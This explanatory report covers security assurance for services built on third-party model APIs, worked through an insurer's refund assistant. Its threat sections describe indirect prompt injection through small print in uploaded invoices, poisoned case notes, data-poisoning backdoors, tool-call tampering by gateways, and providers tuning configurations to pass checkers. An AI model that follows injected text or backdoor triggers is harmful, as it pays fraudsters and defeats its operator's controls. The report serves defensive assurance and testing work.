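# Security assurance for AI services built on third-party model APIs

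## What does it mean to assure the security of a service whose model is rented?

Security assurance means collecting evidence that a system will withstand attack and misuse, so that its users have reason to trust it. Its methods were developed for software that the owner or a hired tester could open and inspect. Many services now rely on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives, and the organisation behind the service often neither trains nor runs that model. It sends each request over the internet to another company's application programming interface (API) and pays by volume. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for attaching verifiable evidence to API responses, describes this as moving the trust boundary outward, because the organisation now relies on someone else's API for the origin and integrity of its answers as well as for uptime.

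The provider is the company that hosts a model and sells access to it, and the customer is the organisation that builds a service on that model. The customer's software reaches the model at an endpoint, which consists of a network address and a model name. Requests often pass through a gateway, an intermediary that forwards them to one or more providers. Some writers call the gateway a router, relay or proxy.

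### What counts as assurance

The *Security Assurance* page in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists six definitions. The most exacting defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a security or privacy claim holds or will hold. Assurance therefore requires a claim specific enough to test, such as "no text from an outsider will make the service pay out money it does not owe", rather than "the service is secure".

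Penetration testing gathers evidence by attacking the system. The *CHECK penetration testing* page from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defines it as an attempt to breach some or all of a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". Supply-chain assurance covers the parts that the organisation did not make. NIST's *supply chain assurance* entry defines it as confidence that the supply chain will deliver elements, processes and information that function as expected. The groundwork, according to NCSC's *Mapping your supply chain*, is to record who the suppliers are and keep that record current. For software, much of the checking relies on the cryptographic hash, a short string that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters that file. A customer can hash a library it downloads, but it cannot hash a rented model's weights (the numbers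 set by training) because it never receives them.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a security claim about a named system asserts both that some configuration had the property when testers examined it and that later requests under the same name reach that configuration. Any finding about a rented model can therefore be correct for the configuration tested and still leave the customer unsure whether the one handling later requests has the same property.

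### A refund, step by step

Suppose an insurer has a claims assistant that calls a provider's model through a gateway run by a separate company. The assistant can search the insurer's policy documents, keep notes on past cases, and issue refunds of up to €200 without an employee's approval. A policyholder writes that an airline broke the wheel of her suitcase and asks for €140.

The insurer's application code receives the message, checks that she has logged in and attaches her policy number. It then passes the message to an orchestration library, an often open-source package of code that assembles the model's input and manages the exchange. The library puts a system prompt before her message, containing the insurer's standing instructions on what the assistant may pay for and how it should behave. In a step called retrieval, the library searches the insurer's documents and case notes for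 relevant passages, in this case the baggage clause and a note about an earlier suitcase, and adds them to the input. Anthropic, one of the large providers, warns in its documentation that the results depend on the quality of the material searched. The library also attaches descriptions of the tools that the model may request, including one that issues refunds.

All this goes to the gateway, which authenticates the caller, picks an account with a provider, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, relays the response and records usage for billing (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *The Proxy Knows Too Much*). Enterprises commonly use LiteLLM as their gateway, according to *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026). The gateway ends the insurer's encrypted session and opens a new encrypted one to the provider, so the policyholder's message,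 the retrieved documents and the model's reply are all in plain text inside it.

The model name selects a serving configuration at the provider's endpoint. This configuration is everything behind the endpoint that affects the answer, including, according to Ristea and Mavroudis, the weights, the provider's own system prompts, misuse filters, sampling settings, serving software and hardware. If the insurer has paid for fine-tuning, the weights will also reflect that. Anthropic's *Glossary* describes fine-tuning as further training of a model that has already had its general training.

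The model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the natural logarithm of that probability is the token's log probability (a probability of one half gives about −0.69). The serving software then picks a token. When a setting called temperature is near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often. Two identical requests can therefore get different answers even when nothing has changed.

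For the suitcase, the model first returns a tool call, a piece of structured text that names the refund function and supplies the case number, the sum and a bank account. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide says that the application runs the code itself, then sends the result back to the model with the original prompt and the tool call to get a final text. Here, the insurer's code checks that €140 is under the €200 limit and makes the payment. The model then writes a polite confirmation, and the library files a new case note that a later search may retrieve. The refund takes two requests and two responses, all of which pass through the gateway.

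### Who controls each layer, and what the insurer can see

| Layer | Who controls it | What the insurer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Application code and refund tool | The insurer | Source code, logs and payments |
| Orchestration library | Outside developers write it; the insurer chooses a version and runs it | Source code, version and hash of its own copy |
| Policy documents and case notes | The insurer keeps the store; policyholders, repair shops and others supply some of the text | The full text, and its origin if someone recorded it |
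| Gateway | The gateway's operator | What it sent, what came back and the bill; usually not what the gateway forwarded |
| Provider's filters, prompts, settings, software and hardware | The provider | Public documentation and whatever metadata comes with a response |
| Model weights | The provider | Outputs, with log probabilities if the endpoint returns them |

The evidence in the lower rows is weaker than it looks. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 gateways that offer GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They stress that the gateway controls both the model name in the response and the invoice, so neither can confirm what the gateway did. Metadata directly from a provider is little better. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), which reports repeated measurements on shared endpoints, concludes that none of the fields its tested providers expose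 is enough to identify a fixed version from a model name.

Responsibility for the parts of a service is divided differently from visibility into them. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, aims for exactly one accountable party per component. For an application on a managed platform, it makes the customer responsible for the system prompt, the provider of the agent software for the tool-calling prompts, and the model provider for the built-in safety prompts. Retrieved documents are a shared responsibility, which is hard to reconcile with the one-party rule, and they are the material through which outsiders' text gets in. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's division of roles, the insurer is both an application provider, responsible for controls in the product it builds, and an AI customer, responsible for controlling the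 risks of the AI services it uses.

CoSAI works through a case similar to the claims assistant, in which a prompt injection (text that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction) leads a chatbot to expose personal data. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses, and the application developer is responsible for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. This division is sensible, but it makes the insurer responsible for controls that it must design around a model it cannot examine. Companies disagree about whether the arrangement is a good one. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) reports an industry meeting where some participants said they paid for popular models partly to pass the burden of vulnerabilities to the companies that maintain them. One participant warned that "prompt injection is *your*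 problem", and others worried about what those companies would do with their data.

CoSAI also lists the evidence a customer should ask for. A model provider should supply documentation of the model and its training data, bias evaluations, adversarial testing results and a bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of components with their versions and origins. A platform provider should supply an independent audit report and a summary of its penetration tests. The insurer should collect these documents, but each describes the supplier's system only as it was at the time of writing.

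### Judging a model by its answers

The remaining option is to send the model questions and study its answers. Because answers vary by chance, this requires a hypothesis test, which estimates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed.

Suppose the insurer keeps a large pool of coverage questions with known answers and draws 200 at random for each test. The assistant gets 180 right in March and 166 in April. An unchanged model would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about 4% of the time. The false-alarm rate is the chance that a test indicates a change when there is none. The April result counts as a change if the insurer has set this rate at 5%, but not if it has set it at 1%. At 5%, a weekly test would also produce two or three false alarms a year. Power is the chance that the test detects a real change.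 If the model's true accuracy had fallen from 90% to 83%, this test would detect the fall only a little more than half the time. Using more questions would increase both the power and the cost of the test.

Wu and colleagues compared the gateways' answers with answers from the official APIs, then repeated the comparison 11 to 18 days later on 35 gateway-model pairs. Seven pairs gained or lost a warning flag between the rounds. Some of those gateways may have changed in the meantime, and others may have been close to the threshold for a flag. This is a good reason not to accuse a supplier after only one round of testing.

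### Four threats

Someone who can write text that the model will learn from or read can poison its data, even if the provider and the gateway both work perfectly. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to services built on language models, includes insiders and holders of stolen credentials who alter fine-tuning or retrieval data, as well as users who poison the feedback that a provider trains on. The simplest such attack on the claims assistant needs no break-in. A claimant uploads a repair invoice with a sentence in small print stating that the insurer has pre-approved all invoices from this workshop. The assistant copies that into its case notes, and for months afterwards the search retrieves the note whenever the workshop's name appears. The €200 limit applies to each payment but doesn't restrict how many are made. Poisoned training data could also leave a backdoor in the model,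 a hidden behaviour such as approving any claim that contains a particular odd phrase.

In a silent update, the provider changes some part of the serving configuration without telling customers, usually with good intentions. In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that the model GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced this to a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and withdrew it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis observe that the name GPT-4o stayed the same. A claims assistant built on such a model would be more likely to accept a policyholder's account without question. An update could also change the format of the output. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, compared several Claude models on small programming tasks and found that some wrapped their output in extra fields or added explanations nobody had asked for.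 If an update brought a change of that kind, the insurer's code might no longer recognise a refund request. Security testing also goes out of date. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) warns that earlier safety validation and guardrails may no longer apply after an unannounced change.

Model substitution means that some or all requests go to a model other than the one advertised. The obvious motive is to save money, and the obvious suspect is an intermediary between the customer and the provider, although a host can do it too. The risk is clearest with shadow APIs, unofficial resale services that claim to give access to a named model without documenting where they send requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of such services, uses the term "model provenance integrity" for the requirement that the advertised model be the one that answers. Wu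 and colleagues flagged seven of ten low-price gateways for answers that differed from the official ones, compared with two of ten that charged the official price or more. This does not prove substitution, because altered instructions or cached answers could have the same effect. For the insurer, a weaker model might misread an exclusion clause or follow an injected instruction that the advertised model would resist. Any penetration test the insurer ran directly against the provider would have tested a different model from the one now deciding claims.

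In tampering in transit, the right model answers, but somebody alters the request or the response on the way. Xie and colleagues explain that a changed tool call is hard to spot because it still fits the format the application expects, and the application never sees the original. In the suitcase case, the attacker would replace the bank account number but leave the €140 unchanged, so the claim would still pass the insurer's check on the amount. The attacker may be an intruder rather than the gateway's operator. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) reports that intruders have exploited LiteLLM gateways and harvested credentials. It is unclear how common tampering is. Wu and colleagues found no confirmed injected content in 3,332 responses, but they sent ordinary coding and setup requests, which would not trigger an attack that waits for a payment or a password.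 Four of their gateways returned tool calls in the first round even though the request had forbidden them, but none did in the second.

The four can look identical to the insurer, because each may first appear as a refund that should not have gone out, but their remedies differ. The insurer can delete a poisoned note the same afternoon. After a silent update, it can only adapt its prompts or complain to the provider, and if the gateway is dishonest, it needs a new supplier. The distinction between an update and a substitution also depends partly on wording. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a provider that installs a new configuration and tunes it to give the old answers to the questions a checker is likely to ask. The provider classes the new configuration as the same system, so by its own account it has substituted nothing. Whether the insurer has grounds for complaint then depends on what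 the provider promised the model name would refer to.

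## Which checks designed for owned code stop working?

A vulnerability notice for ordinary software lists the affected versions, and anyone who runs the program can check whether theirs is among them. This works because security engineers who have a copy of a program can read it, hash it, keep it at one version, run it in a test environment, expect it to behave the same way twice, and install a fix when one comes out. The insurer can still do all of this with its own code and its orchestration library, but with the rented model, each of these checks either fails or covers much less.

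### Reading and hashing

Reading source code lets a reviewer find faults that no test triggered. A reviewer at the insurer can follow every path through the refund tool's code and confirm that none skips the €200 limit. The reviewer can't check the model this way because the provider keeps the weights. Access to the weights would be of limited help anyway, because they are billions of numbers and nobody can yet work out from them what the model will do with every possible invoice. The insurer can still read its system prompt, its tool descriptions and the text its software assembles for each request, where an instruction planted by an outsider would normally appear.

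Hashing ties a finding to one exact file. Ristea and Mavroudis describe how software developers came to depend on it. Git, the usual system for tracking versions of code, identifies each commit by a hash of its contents, whereas a tag is a label that a maintainer can move. Package names proved even less reliable. In 2016, the removal of a small package called left-pad from the npm registry broke thousands of other projects, and attackers upload malicious packages under names that resemble popular ones. Developers responded by recording the exact version of every dependency in lockfiles and checking the hashes of what they download.

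A hosted model has no equivalent of a program's hash, because the provider assembles the serving configuration when a request arrives. Even if the provider published a hash of the weights, customers could verify less with it than they can with a program's hash. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same open-weight models through five inference engines, the software that loads a model's weights and generates text. One model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its safety training) varied by 8.9 percentage points when only the engine changed. A customer would therefore need to know the engine and its settings as well as the weights.

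### Pinning a version

Pinning a library keeps the insurer on one version until it decides to move. The insurer has its own copy, which stays the same even if its maintainers abandon the project. Pinning a hosted model relies on a promise from the provider. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says the company will not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, but that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, occasionally causing minor differences in behaviour. "Configuration" must therefore exclude some of what runs behind the endpoint. An attack that failed during a security test may have been stopped by a safety classifier, which can change while the model ID stays the same.

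Model names are also easy to misread. Anthropic's model IDs have had no date since the 4.6 generation, but each refers to a fixed snapshot. An older undated name such as claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot. OpenAI's chat-latest is openly subject to change. OpenAI's *Changelog* records four updates to it between June and November 2026, and the company recommends other models for production use.

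Pinning the model version is still worthwhile because it stops the provider from moving the insurer to a new model generation it didn't ask for, which is probably the largest change the insurer could face. But the protection ends when the provider retires the snapshot, and the insurer has no copy to use after that.

### What "it passed in March" refers to

Suppose testers attacked the claims assistant in March and found no way to make it pay a false claim. In September, a manager wants to rely on that result. Ristea and Mavroudis's definitions show what the manager would be assuming.

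They define a resolution as a mapping r: I → S ∪ {⊥}, where I is the set of identifiers, S is the set of system configurations that matter for the security claim, and ⊥ means that an identifier maps to no configuration. The configuration that an identifier maps to is its referent.

Referential stability means that a name keeps referring to the same configuration. A resolution r is stable for an identifier i over a context C if r(i; c) is the same configuration for every observation c in C. The context may be a period of time, a jurisdiction, a group of users or a combination of these. Stability therefore depends on the name, the route and the context. A model name could be stable for a week but not for a year, or stable for requests sent directly to the provider but not for those sent through a gateway.

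A security claim is bound if its identifier resolves to a configuration, and to the same one throughout the context in which people will use the claim. Stability alone isn't enough, because a retired identifier that always returns an error is also stable. A claim that fails either condition is unbound. It may be true of the configuration the testers examined, but nobody can reliably get back to that configuration later from the identifier.

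The claims assistant's identifier includes the model name and the hashes of the insurer's own code. The context runs from March to September and covers real policyholders' requests, sent from the insurer's account through its gateway. The hashes are stable over that context, but the insurer has no evidence that the model name is. "The assistant passed its security test in March" is fine as a statement about March, but it becomes an unbound claim when the manager uses it as a reason to trust the assistant in September. If new testers then extract a payment, the insurer will not know whether the March testers missed something, the September testers used better methods, or the configuration changed.

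Ristea and Mavroudis describe the same difficulty for researchers trying to replicate a result and for auditors. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's model Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and regulators in Europe and the United States took action. It remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed as the remedy. Auditors who can't identify the version can repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every interaction as possibly uncertified, and both are expensive. The problem also arises between hosts. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, and a shared model name doesn't guarantee that a test result from one company's service applies to the other's.

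The insurer can at least word its claims more carefully. Pape and colleagues recommend that anyone testing a managed service record the provider, the exact model identifier, the date and all the request parameters, and treat the result as time-dependent. If requests go through a router, they also recommend recording which provider and model it selected for each request, and whether it could retry or fall back to another. Some claims, such as "No single refund exceeds €200", depend on the insurer's code and not on the model, so a hash of that code is enough to tie the claim to a specific version.

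### A field meant to identify the configuration

OpenAI's API responses can include a short string called system_fingerprint, which resembles a version number for the serving configuration. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes it as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration options. According to that guide, the string changes when the customer alters the request parameters or when OpenAI updates its numerical configuration, which might happen "a few times a year".

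Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the field could serve as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they collected 69,600 values, 11,600 for each of six model names. For each measurement, they sent 100 requests with the same prompt, a temperature of zero and a fixed seed (a number meant to make random choices repeatable). All requests came from one US account at one network address. Nothing on the customer's side varied, so any variation in the field had to come from OpenAI's side.

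| Model name | Kind of name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Dated snapshot | 19% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Dated snapshot | 15% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Dated snapshot | 10% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 10% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Dated snapshot | 8% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 7% | 223 |

The fingerprints rotated even under the dated snapshots. Two random responses from the gpt-4.1 data would have the same fingerprint at most about 7% of the time. An insurer that repeated its security test whenever the fingerprint changed would be testing constantly.

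This does not mean that gpt-4.1 behaved in 223 different ways. OpenAI has not published exactly what determines the field. A new value might mean only that the request went to another group of machines, and the study did not compare the answers. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that the figures undermine the assumption that a dated name leads to a consistent serving configuration. By their own definition, however, a resolution fails only when one name leads to *materially* different configurations, and a string of unknown meaning cannot show which differences are material. The figures more firmly support the conclusion that the identifier is unstable. Customers cannot rely on an unchanged value either, because they do not know whether a new misuse filter would alter it.

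The field's values evidently reflect something about the model, mixed with something else that changes all the time. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot, or 94% of that snapshot's total, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the alias pointed to that snapshot. The May and November 2024 snapshots shared none with any other name. A better-documented version of the field might have been useful, but OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference now lists both the field and the seed setting as deprecated, and Ristea and Mavroudis note that the newer Responses API lacks the field. GPT-6 Astra requires the Responses API for tool calls, so a claims assistant that uses that model to issue refunds would not receive a fingerprint.

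### Running a copy in a test environment

Testers can install ordinary software on an isolated machine, break it, restore the machine and try again. The results apply to production because it runs the same build. The insurer can make a test copy of the claims assistant, with invented policyholders and a refund tool that moves no money, but that copy still has to call the provider's live endpoint.

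The test copy and the real assistant may reach different configurations at the provider. Ristea and Mavroudis list the user, region, account tier and request path among the things that could affect which configuration handles a request. A provider may also introduce a change gradually, or compare versions by giving them to different users. The insurer should therefore test from the same region and type of account that it uses in production, although this does not remove all the uncertainty. Even a setting the insurer explicitly requests may not be applied. OpenAI warns that the service tier reported in a response can differ from the one requested.

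Testers also cannot switch off the provider's defences to test the model alone. OpenAI runs a monitor alongside GPT-6 Astra that checks agents' work in supported requests and can stop a conversation for review. If an attack fails in a test, the model may have resisted it or the monitor may have stopped it. Testers cannot tell how long the monitor will stay unchanged, because only OpenAI has that information.

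Testers can still test the insurer's own code separately from the model. They can replace the model with a script that returns the most damaging tool calls they can think of, such as fifty refunds of €199 to one bank account, and see how the code responds. This test would expose the missing limit on the number of payments, and its result would hold for any model the provider might later serve under the same name.

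### Getting the same answer twice

Programmers run old inputs through a new version of a program and treat any difference in the output as a sign that something changed. After fixing a flaw, they replay the attack to check that it no longer works. Both checks depend on identical inputs producing identical outputs, but a language model can answer identical requests differently, even at a temperature of zero, which should make its output repeatable.

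Floating-point arithmetic is part of the cause. Computers store a model's numbers as a limited number of digits and an exponent, so an addition may round some digits away, and the total can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

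Rounding alone would produce the same slightly wrong answer every time, so something must also change the order of operations. He argues that engineers' common explanation, that a graphics processor's many cores may finish in an unpredictable sequence, is mostly mistaken. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same data, gave results identical to the last bit, and the calculation that produces a model's next-token probabilities typically contains no step that depends on which core finishes first.

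He identifies the main cause as the number of requests the server processes together. To use its processors efficiently, a server groups requests into batches, and its low-level routines divide their sums differently for large and small batches. The insurer's answer therefore depends slightly on how busy the provider is. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical difference can reverse their order, and the model then generates the rest of the answer from different text.

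To see how often this happens, He asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When He substituted routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. These routines slow the model down: in a separate speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and the faster of two repeatable versions took 42. A provider could therefore offer repeatable answers if it accepted slower responses, but customers cannot make the answers repeatable themselves.

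Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the number and version of graphics processors can also change a model's answers, especially for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps. A provider that spreads requests across different machines may therefore compute two identical requests differently.

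Changing the software that runs a model can change its accuracy as well as make its answers vary. Pape and colleagues compared the five engines with a widely used reference implementation, keeping the weights, prompts, hardware and batch size constant and the temperature at zero. On a set of school mathematics problems, one small reasoning model scored 78.5% with the reference implementation and 61.9% with Ollama. Much of the gap came from hidden defaults. Ollama added an extra token to the start of the prompt even when the researchers had set it to leave the prompt unchanged, and it penalised repetition, which degrades long reasoning. Turning off only the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points.

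Other differences came from optimisations that change the order of the arithmetic, and these differences had no consistent direction. The book *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar effect within a single engine. Switching only the component that computes attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another, changed the text for 39% to 55% of prompts.

Pape and colleagues tested only open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on their own machines, and nobody has measured the same effect behind a commercial endpoint. Many of the differences were also tiny. One 30-billion-parameter model's scores on the mathematics problems varied by only 0.09 points across the engines. But a provider might reasonably consider an engine change to be invisible maintenance, and in these experiments it sometimes affected how vulnerable a model was to attack.

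Customers of the newest models often cannot set the temperature to zero. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature or requests for log probabilities, and Anthropic returns an error if a customer sets a non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8. Where customers could set it to zero, Anthropic's API reference warned that results would still not be fully deterministic, and Microsoft says that a fixed seed does not guarantee determinism on its Azure service.

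Repeated testing still works if it measures how often an attack succeeds. The insurer can send the same attack 200 times, record the success rate, and compare it with a later one. One failed replay does not show that a new instruction in the system prompt has blocked the attack, because an attack that works one time in fifty fails on most single attempts even without a fix.

### Installing the fix

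When researchers find a flaw in a library, its maintainers publish a corrected version, and each user decides when to install it. The insurer can try the new version in its test environment first and go back to the old one if something breaks. The provider of a hosted model makes these decisions for all its users.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later it announced that it had fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding images, and it advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The model names stayed the same, so if the insurer had tested GPT-6 Sol on 23 September to see how well it read photographs of repair invoices, only the test date would show that the results came from the faulty version.

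This arrangement has the benefit that every customer got the repair at once, including those that would have taken months to install it themselves. Slow patching is a chronic weakness of ordinary software. OpenAI also announced the change. However, the insurer loses the chance to test the change before it takes effect, or to refuse it. It can still repair the parts it controls by tightening a tool's permissions or rewriting a prompt. It can also move to another snapshot, but earlier test results will not apply to the new one.

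### Operating systems and cloud services change too

A sceptical engineer might reply that none of this is new, because a hosted model is one more managed service. Operating systems already update themselves overnight. Companies keep their records in cloud databases that run on software they cannot read or hash, and the operators change that software every week. Security teams manage the risk by reviewing audit reports, signing contracts and monitoring for problems.

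Plenty of ordinary computing relies on promises. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that digital object identifiers, the permanent references attached to academic papers, stay stable because organisations commit to maintaining them, not because of a mathematical guarantee. A provider could make a similar commitment about a model name, and customers could reasonably give it some weight. Anyone who has assessed a cloud service will also be familiar with the need to test again after a while.

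Operating systems are a weaker comparison, because an update normally comes with a build number, and a company can usually delay it and try it on a few machines first. A cloud database is closer, since its customers may have no more control than the insurer has. But a database has a specification, which requires it to return the records customers stored and refuse users who lack permission. Even if the operator replaces everything underneath, both the operator and the customer can test whether the database still meets that specification.

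The insurer relies on the model to ignore a sentence in small print claiming that the insurer has pre-approved an invoice, but no specification states that the model will do so. A provider could improve the model by every measure it tracks and still weaken this behaviour without knowing that anyone depended on it, much as OpenAI made GPT-4o too agreeable in 2025. Customers sometimes come to depend on unspecified behaviour in conventional services too, but with a language model, nearly all the behaviour that matters for security is unspecified.

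This is a reason to move as much of the claims assistant's security as possible into parts that do have a specification. For example, a rule in the insurer's code that sends every change of bank account to an employee will still work after a model update that the insurer never hears about, while a system prompt instruction to be careful with bank accounts may stop working.

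## What can a penetration test establish, and for how long?

A successful attack during a test proves that the claims assistant had a weakness that day, but a failed attack proves much less. A long run of failed attacks puts an upper bound on how often attacks of that kind succeed, though the bound is higher than most people expect and applies only to the configuration tested. Testers can also read the insurer's own code for flaws that their attacks missed, but they can test the model only by attacking it, and the provider may restrict which attacks they can try.

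### Attackers and scope

Testers start with a threat model, which describes who might attack the service, what those people can reach and what they want. For an insurer's claims assistant, a policyholder can log in, type messages and upload files. A repair workshop never logs in, but its invoices end up in the model's input. A thief with the insurer's gateway key could send requests without going through the website. The threat model also has to describe what each attacker knows. Testers who receive the system prompt and tool descriptions know more than most claimants, but giving them this information saves days of guesswork, and a patient claimant might extract the same text from the assistant anyway.

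The scope sets out which parts the testers may attack. For companies that use an established provider's API, Schellman's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024) recommends looking at API keys, how the model's output is handled and how costs are monitored, since the provider secures its own endpoints. That is reasonable for a chatbot that only writes text, but the claims assistant also pays out money, so the scope must include the refund tool, the document search and the case notes. Schellman also suggests asking what the worst possible outcome would be, which here is probably a series of payments to a fraudster's account or the disclosure of medical details from other people's travel claims.

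The provider's rules can add to the scope of the test. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review a model's recommendation on an insurance claim before the insurer acts on it, except when the decision is wholly in the claimant's favour. The assistant may therefore pay the full €140 for the suitcase without review, but a qualified person must review a decision to refuse the claim or pay only €90. Testers should check whether a misleading document can make the assistant send a refusal that no employee has seen.

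### Permission to attack someone else's model

The insurer can give testers written permission to attack its own code, but not the provider's systems. With an ordinary cloud service, a tester can usually attack the customer's website without attacking the operator's equipment. But a prompt injection test always involves the provider's systems, because the hostile text has to reach the provider's model to have any effect.

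Among five large companies, Microsoft has the most welcoming rules for testing. It encourages customers to try to bypass the restrictions in a system prompt, provided they stay within their own account. Testers must stop once they have demonstrated a vulnerability, and they may not attempt denial of service or extract model weights. Since 2017, Microsoft has not required advance approval for penetration tests on Azure, but an outside testing firm needs explicit written authorisation from the owner of the resources.

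Google's position is harder to work out. Its *Cloud Security FAQ* says customers can test their own projects without notifying the company, as long as they follow its acceptable use policy. But that policy forbids customers from probing Google's services for weaknesses or for ways around the services' filters, unless their agreement expressly permits it. The July 2025 version did not list this prohibition, so a test plan that complied then may now need permission. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also bans getting around safety filters, with possible exceptions for scientific or educational work.

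AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, forbids customers from intentionally circumventing safety filters, including those on other companies' models that it hosts. Its policy states no exception for testing, though AWS's *Penetration Testing* page allows customers to test certain services. A test could also interrupt the live assistant. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, automated classifiers check for violations on Bedrock, its model-hosting service, and AWS may suspend a customer that doesn't answer its enquiries. AWS sends these to the email address on the account, so somebody should monitor it during the test.

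Anthropic's policy bans deliberate attempts to bypass the company's guardrails, such as jailbreaking and prompt injection, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". The policy also allows customers to test the security of systems they own, but this permission appears in the section on breaking into computers and networks, and its wording covers only that section. An insurer that relied on it for prompt injection tests would be taking a risk.

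OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" without defining either phrase. Read literally, the first phrase could bar customers from testing their own products before release, though OpenAI is unlikely to intend that. The company grants exceptions to some partners case by case.

The insurer should therefore ask both the provider and the gateway's operator for written permission that names the account, the dates and the kinds of attack. If the provider refuses some kinds of attack, the test will leave out methods that fraudsters would try without permission.

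### Working through the claims assistant

Testers look for ordinary flaws first because they are easy to find and can be the most damaging. They log in as one policyholder and try to open another's claim, first through the website and then by sending requests straight to the insurer's server. The server should take the policy number from the login session. If it takes the number from the model's tool call, anyone who can influence the model's output can choose whose file the assistant opens. An attack on such a flaw usually works every time, so one success is enough to show that the flaw exists, and the testers can confirm the repair by reading the code.

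Prompt injection is less predictable. The hostile instruction can come directly, typed into the conversation by a policyholder, or indirectly, in something the assistant reads as part of its work, such as the workshop's repair invoice. Engineers largely solved a similar problem in databases by sending commands and data separately, but a language model receives the system prompt, the message and the invoice as one sequence of tokens. It is trained to give some of that text priority, but nothing enforces this. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a contest with nearly 2,000 participants and about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, in which indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time on average and direct ones 5.7%. A test limited to hostile chat messages would miss indirect injection, the more dangerous form.

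A penetration test can use a harmless injected instruction. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had their attackers try to trigger a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request. This separates a model's ability to ignore instructions in data from its ability to recognise harm. The insurer could likewise check whether an invoice can make the assistant look up an irrelevant policy clause. It is also easier to get permission for such a test than for one that asks for abusive output.

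Testers then examine what happens to the model's output. If an employee reads the assistant's case summaries in a web browser and the insurer's page doesn't neutralise special characters, a script in a summary could run with the employee's access rights. The testers also check the assistant's tool permissions for powers it doesn't need and for gaps in its limits, such as the missing cap on the number of refunds. To test for data leakage, they place invented secrets in one policyholder's notes and try to extract them from another's account.

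The last item is whether a claimant could run up the bill, for example by uploading a 400-page document or wording a request so that the assistant keeps searching. Flooding the live endpoint to measure this could break the provider's rules, so the testers can replace the model with a script that always requests another search and check whether the insurer's code ever stops the loop.

| Finding | What the insurer can fix | What only the provider can fix |
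|---|---|---|
| One policyholder can open another's claim | Access checks in its own code | – |
| Text in an invoice triggers a tool call | Tool permissions, approval steps, filters, choice of model | The model's tendency to follow such text |
| A case summary runs a script in a browser | The way its pages display model output | – |
| Repeated refunds stay under €200 each | A limit on total payments | – |
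| The assistant reveals another person's details | Which documents the search may return | The model's tendency to repeat what is in its input |
| One user runs up a large bill | Limits on length, tool calls and spending | Limits on the whole account |
| A user gets past the model's safety training | A filter on the output | Safety training and misuse classifiers |

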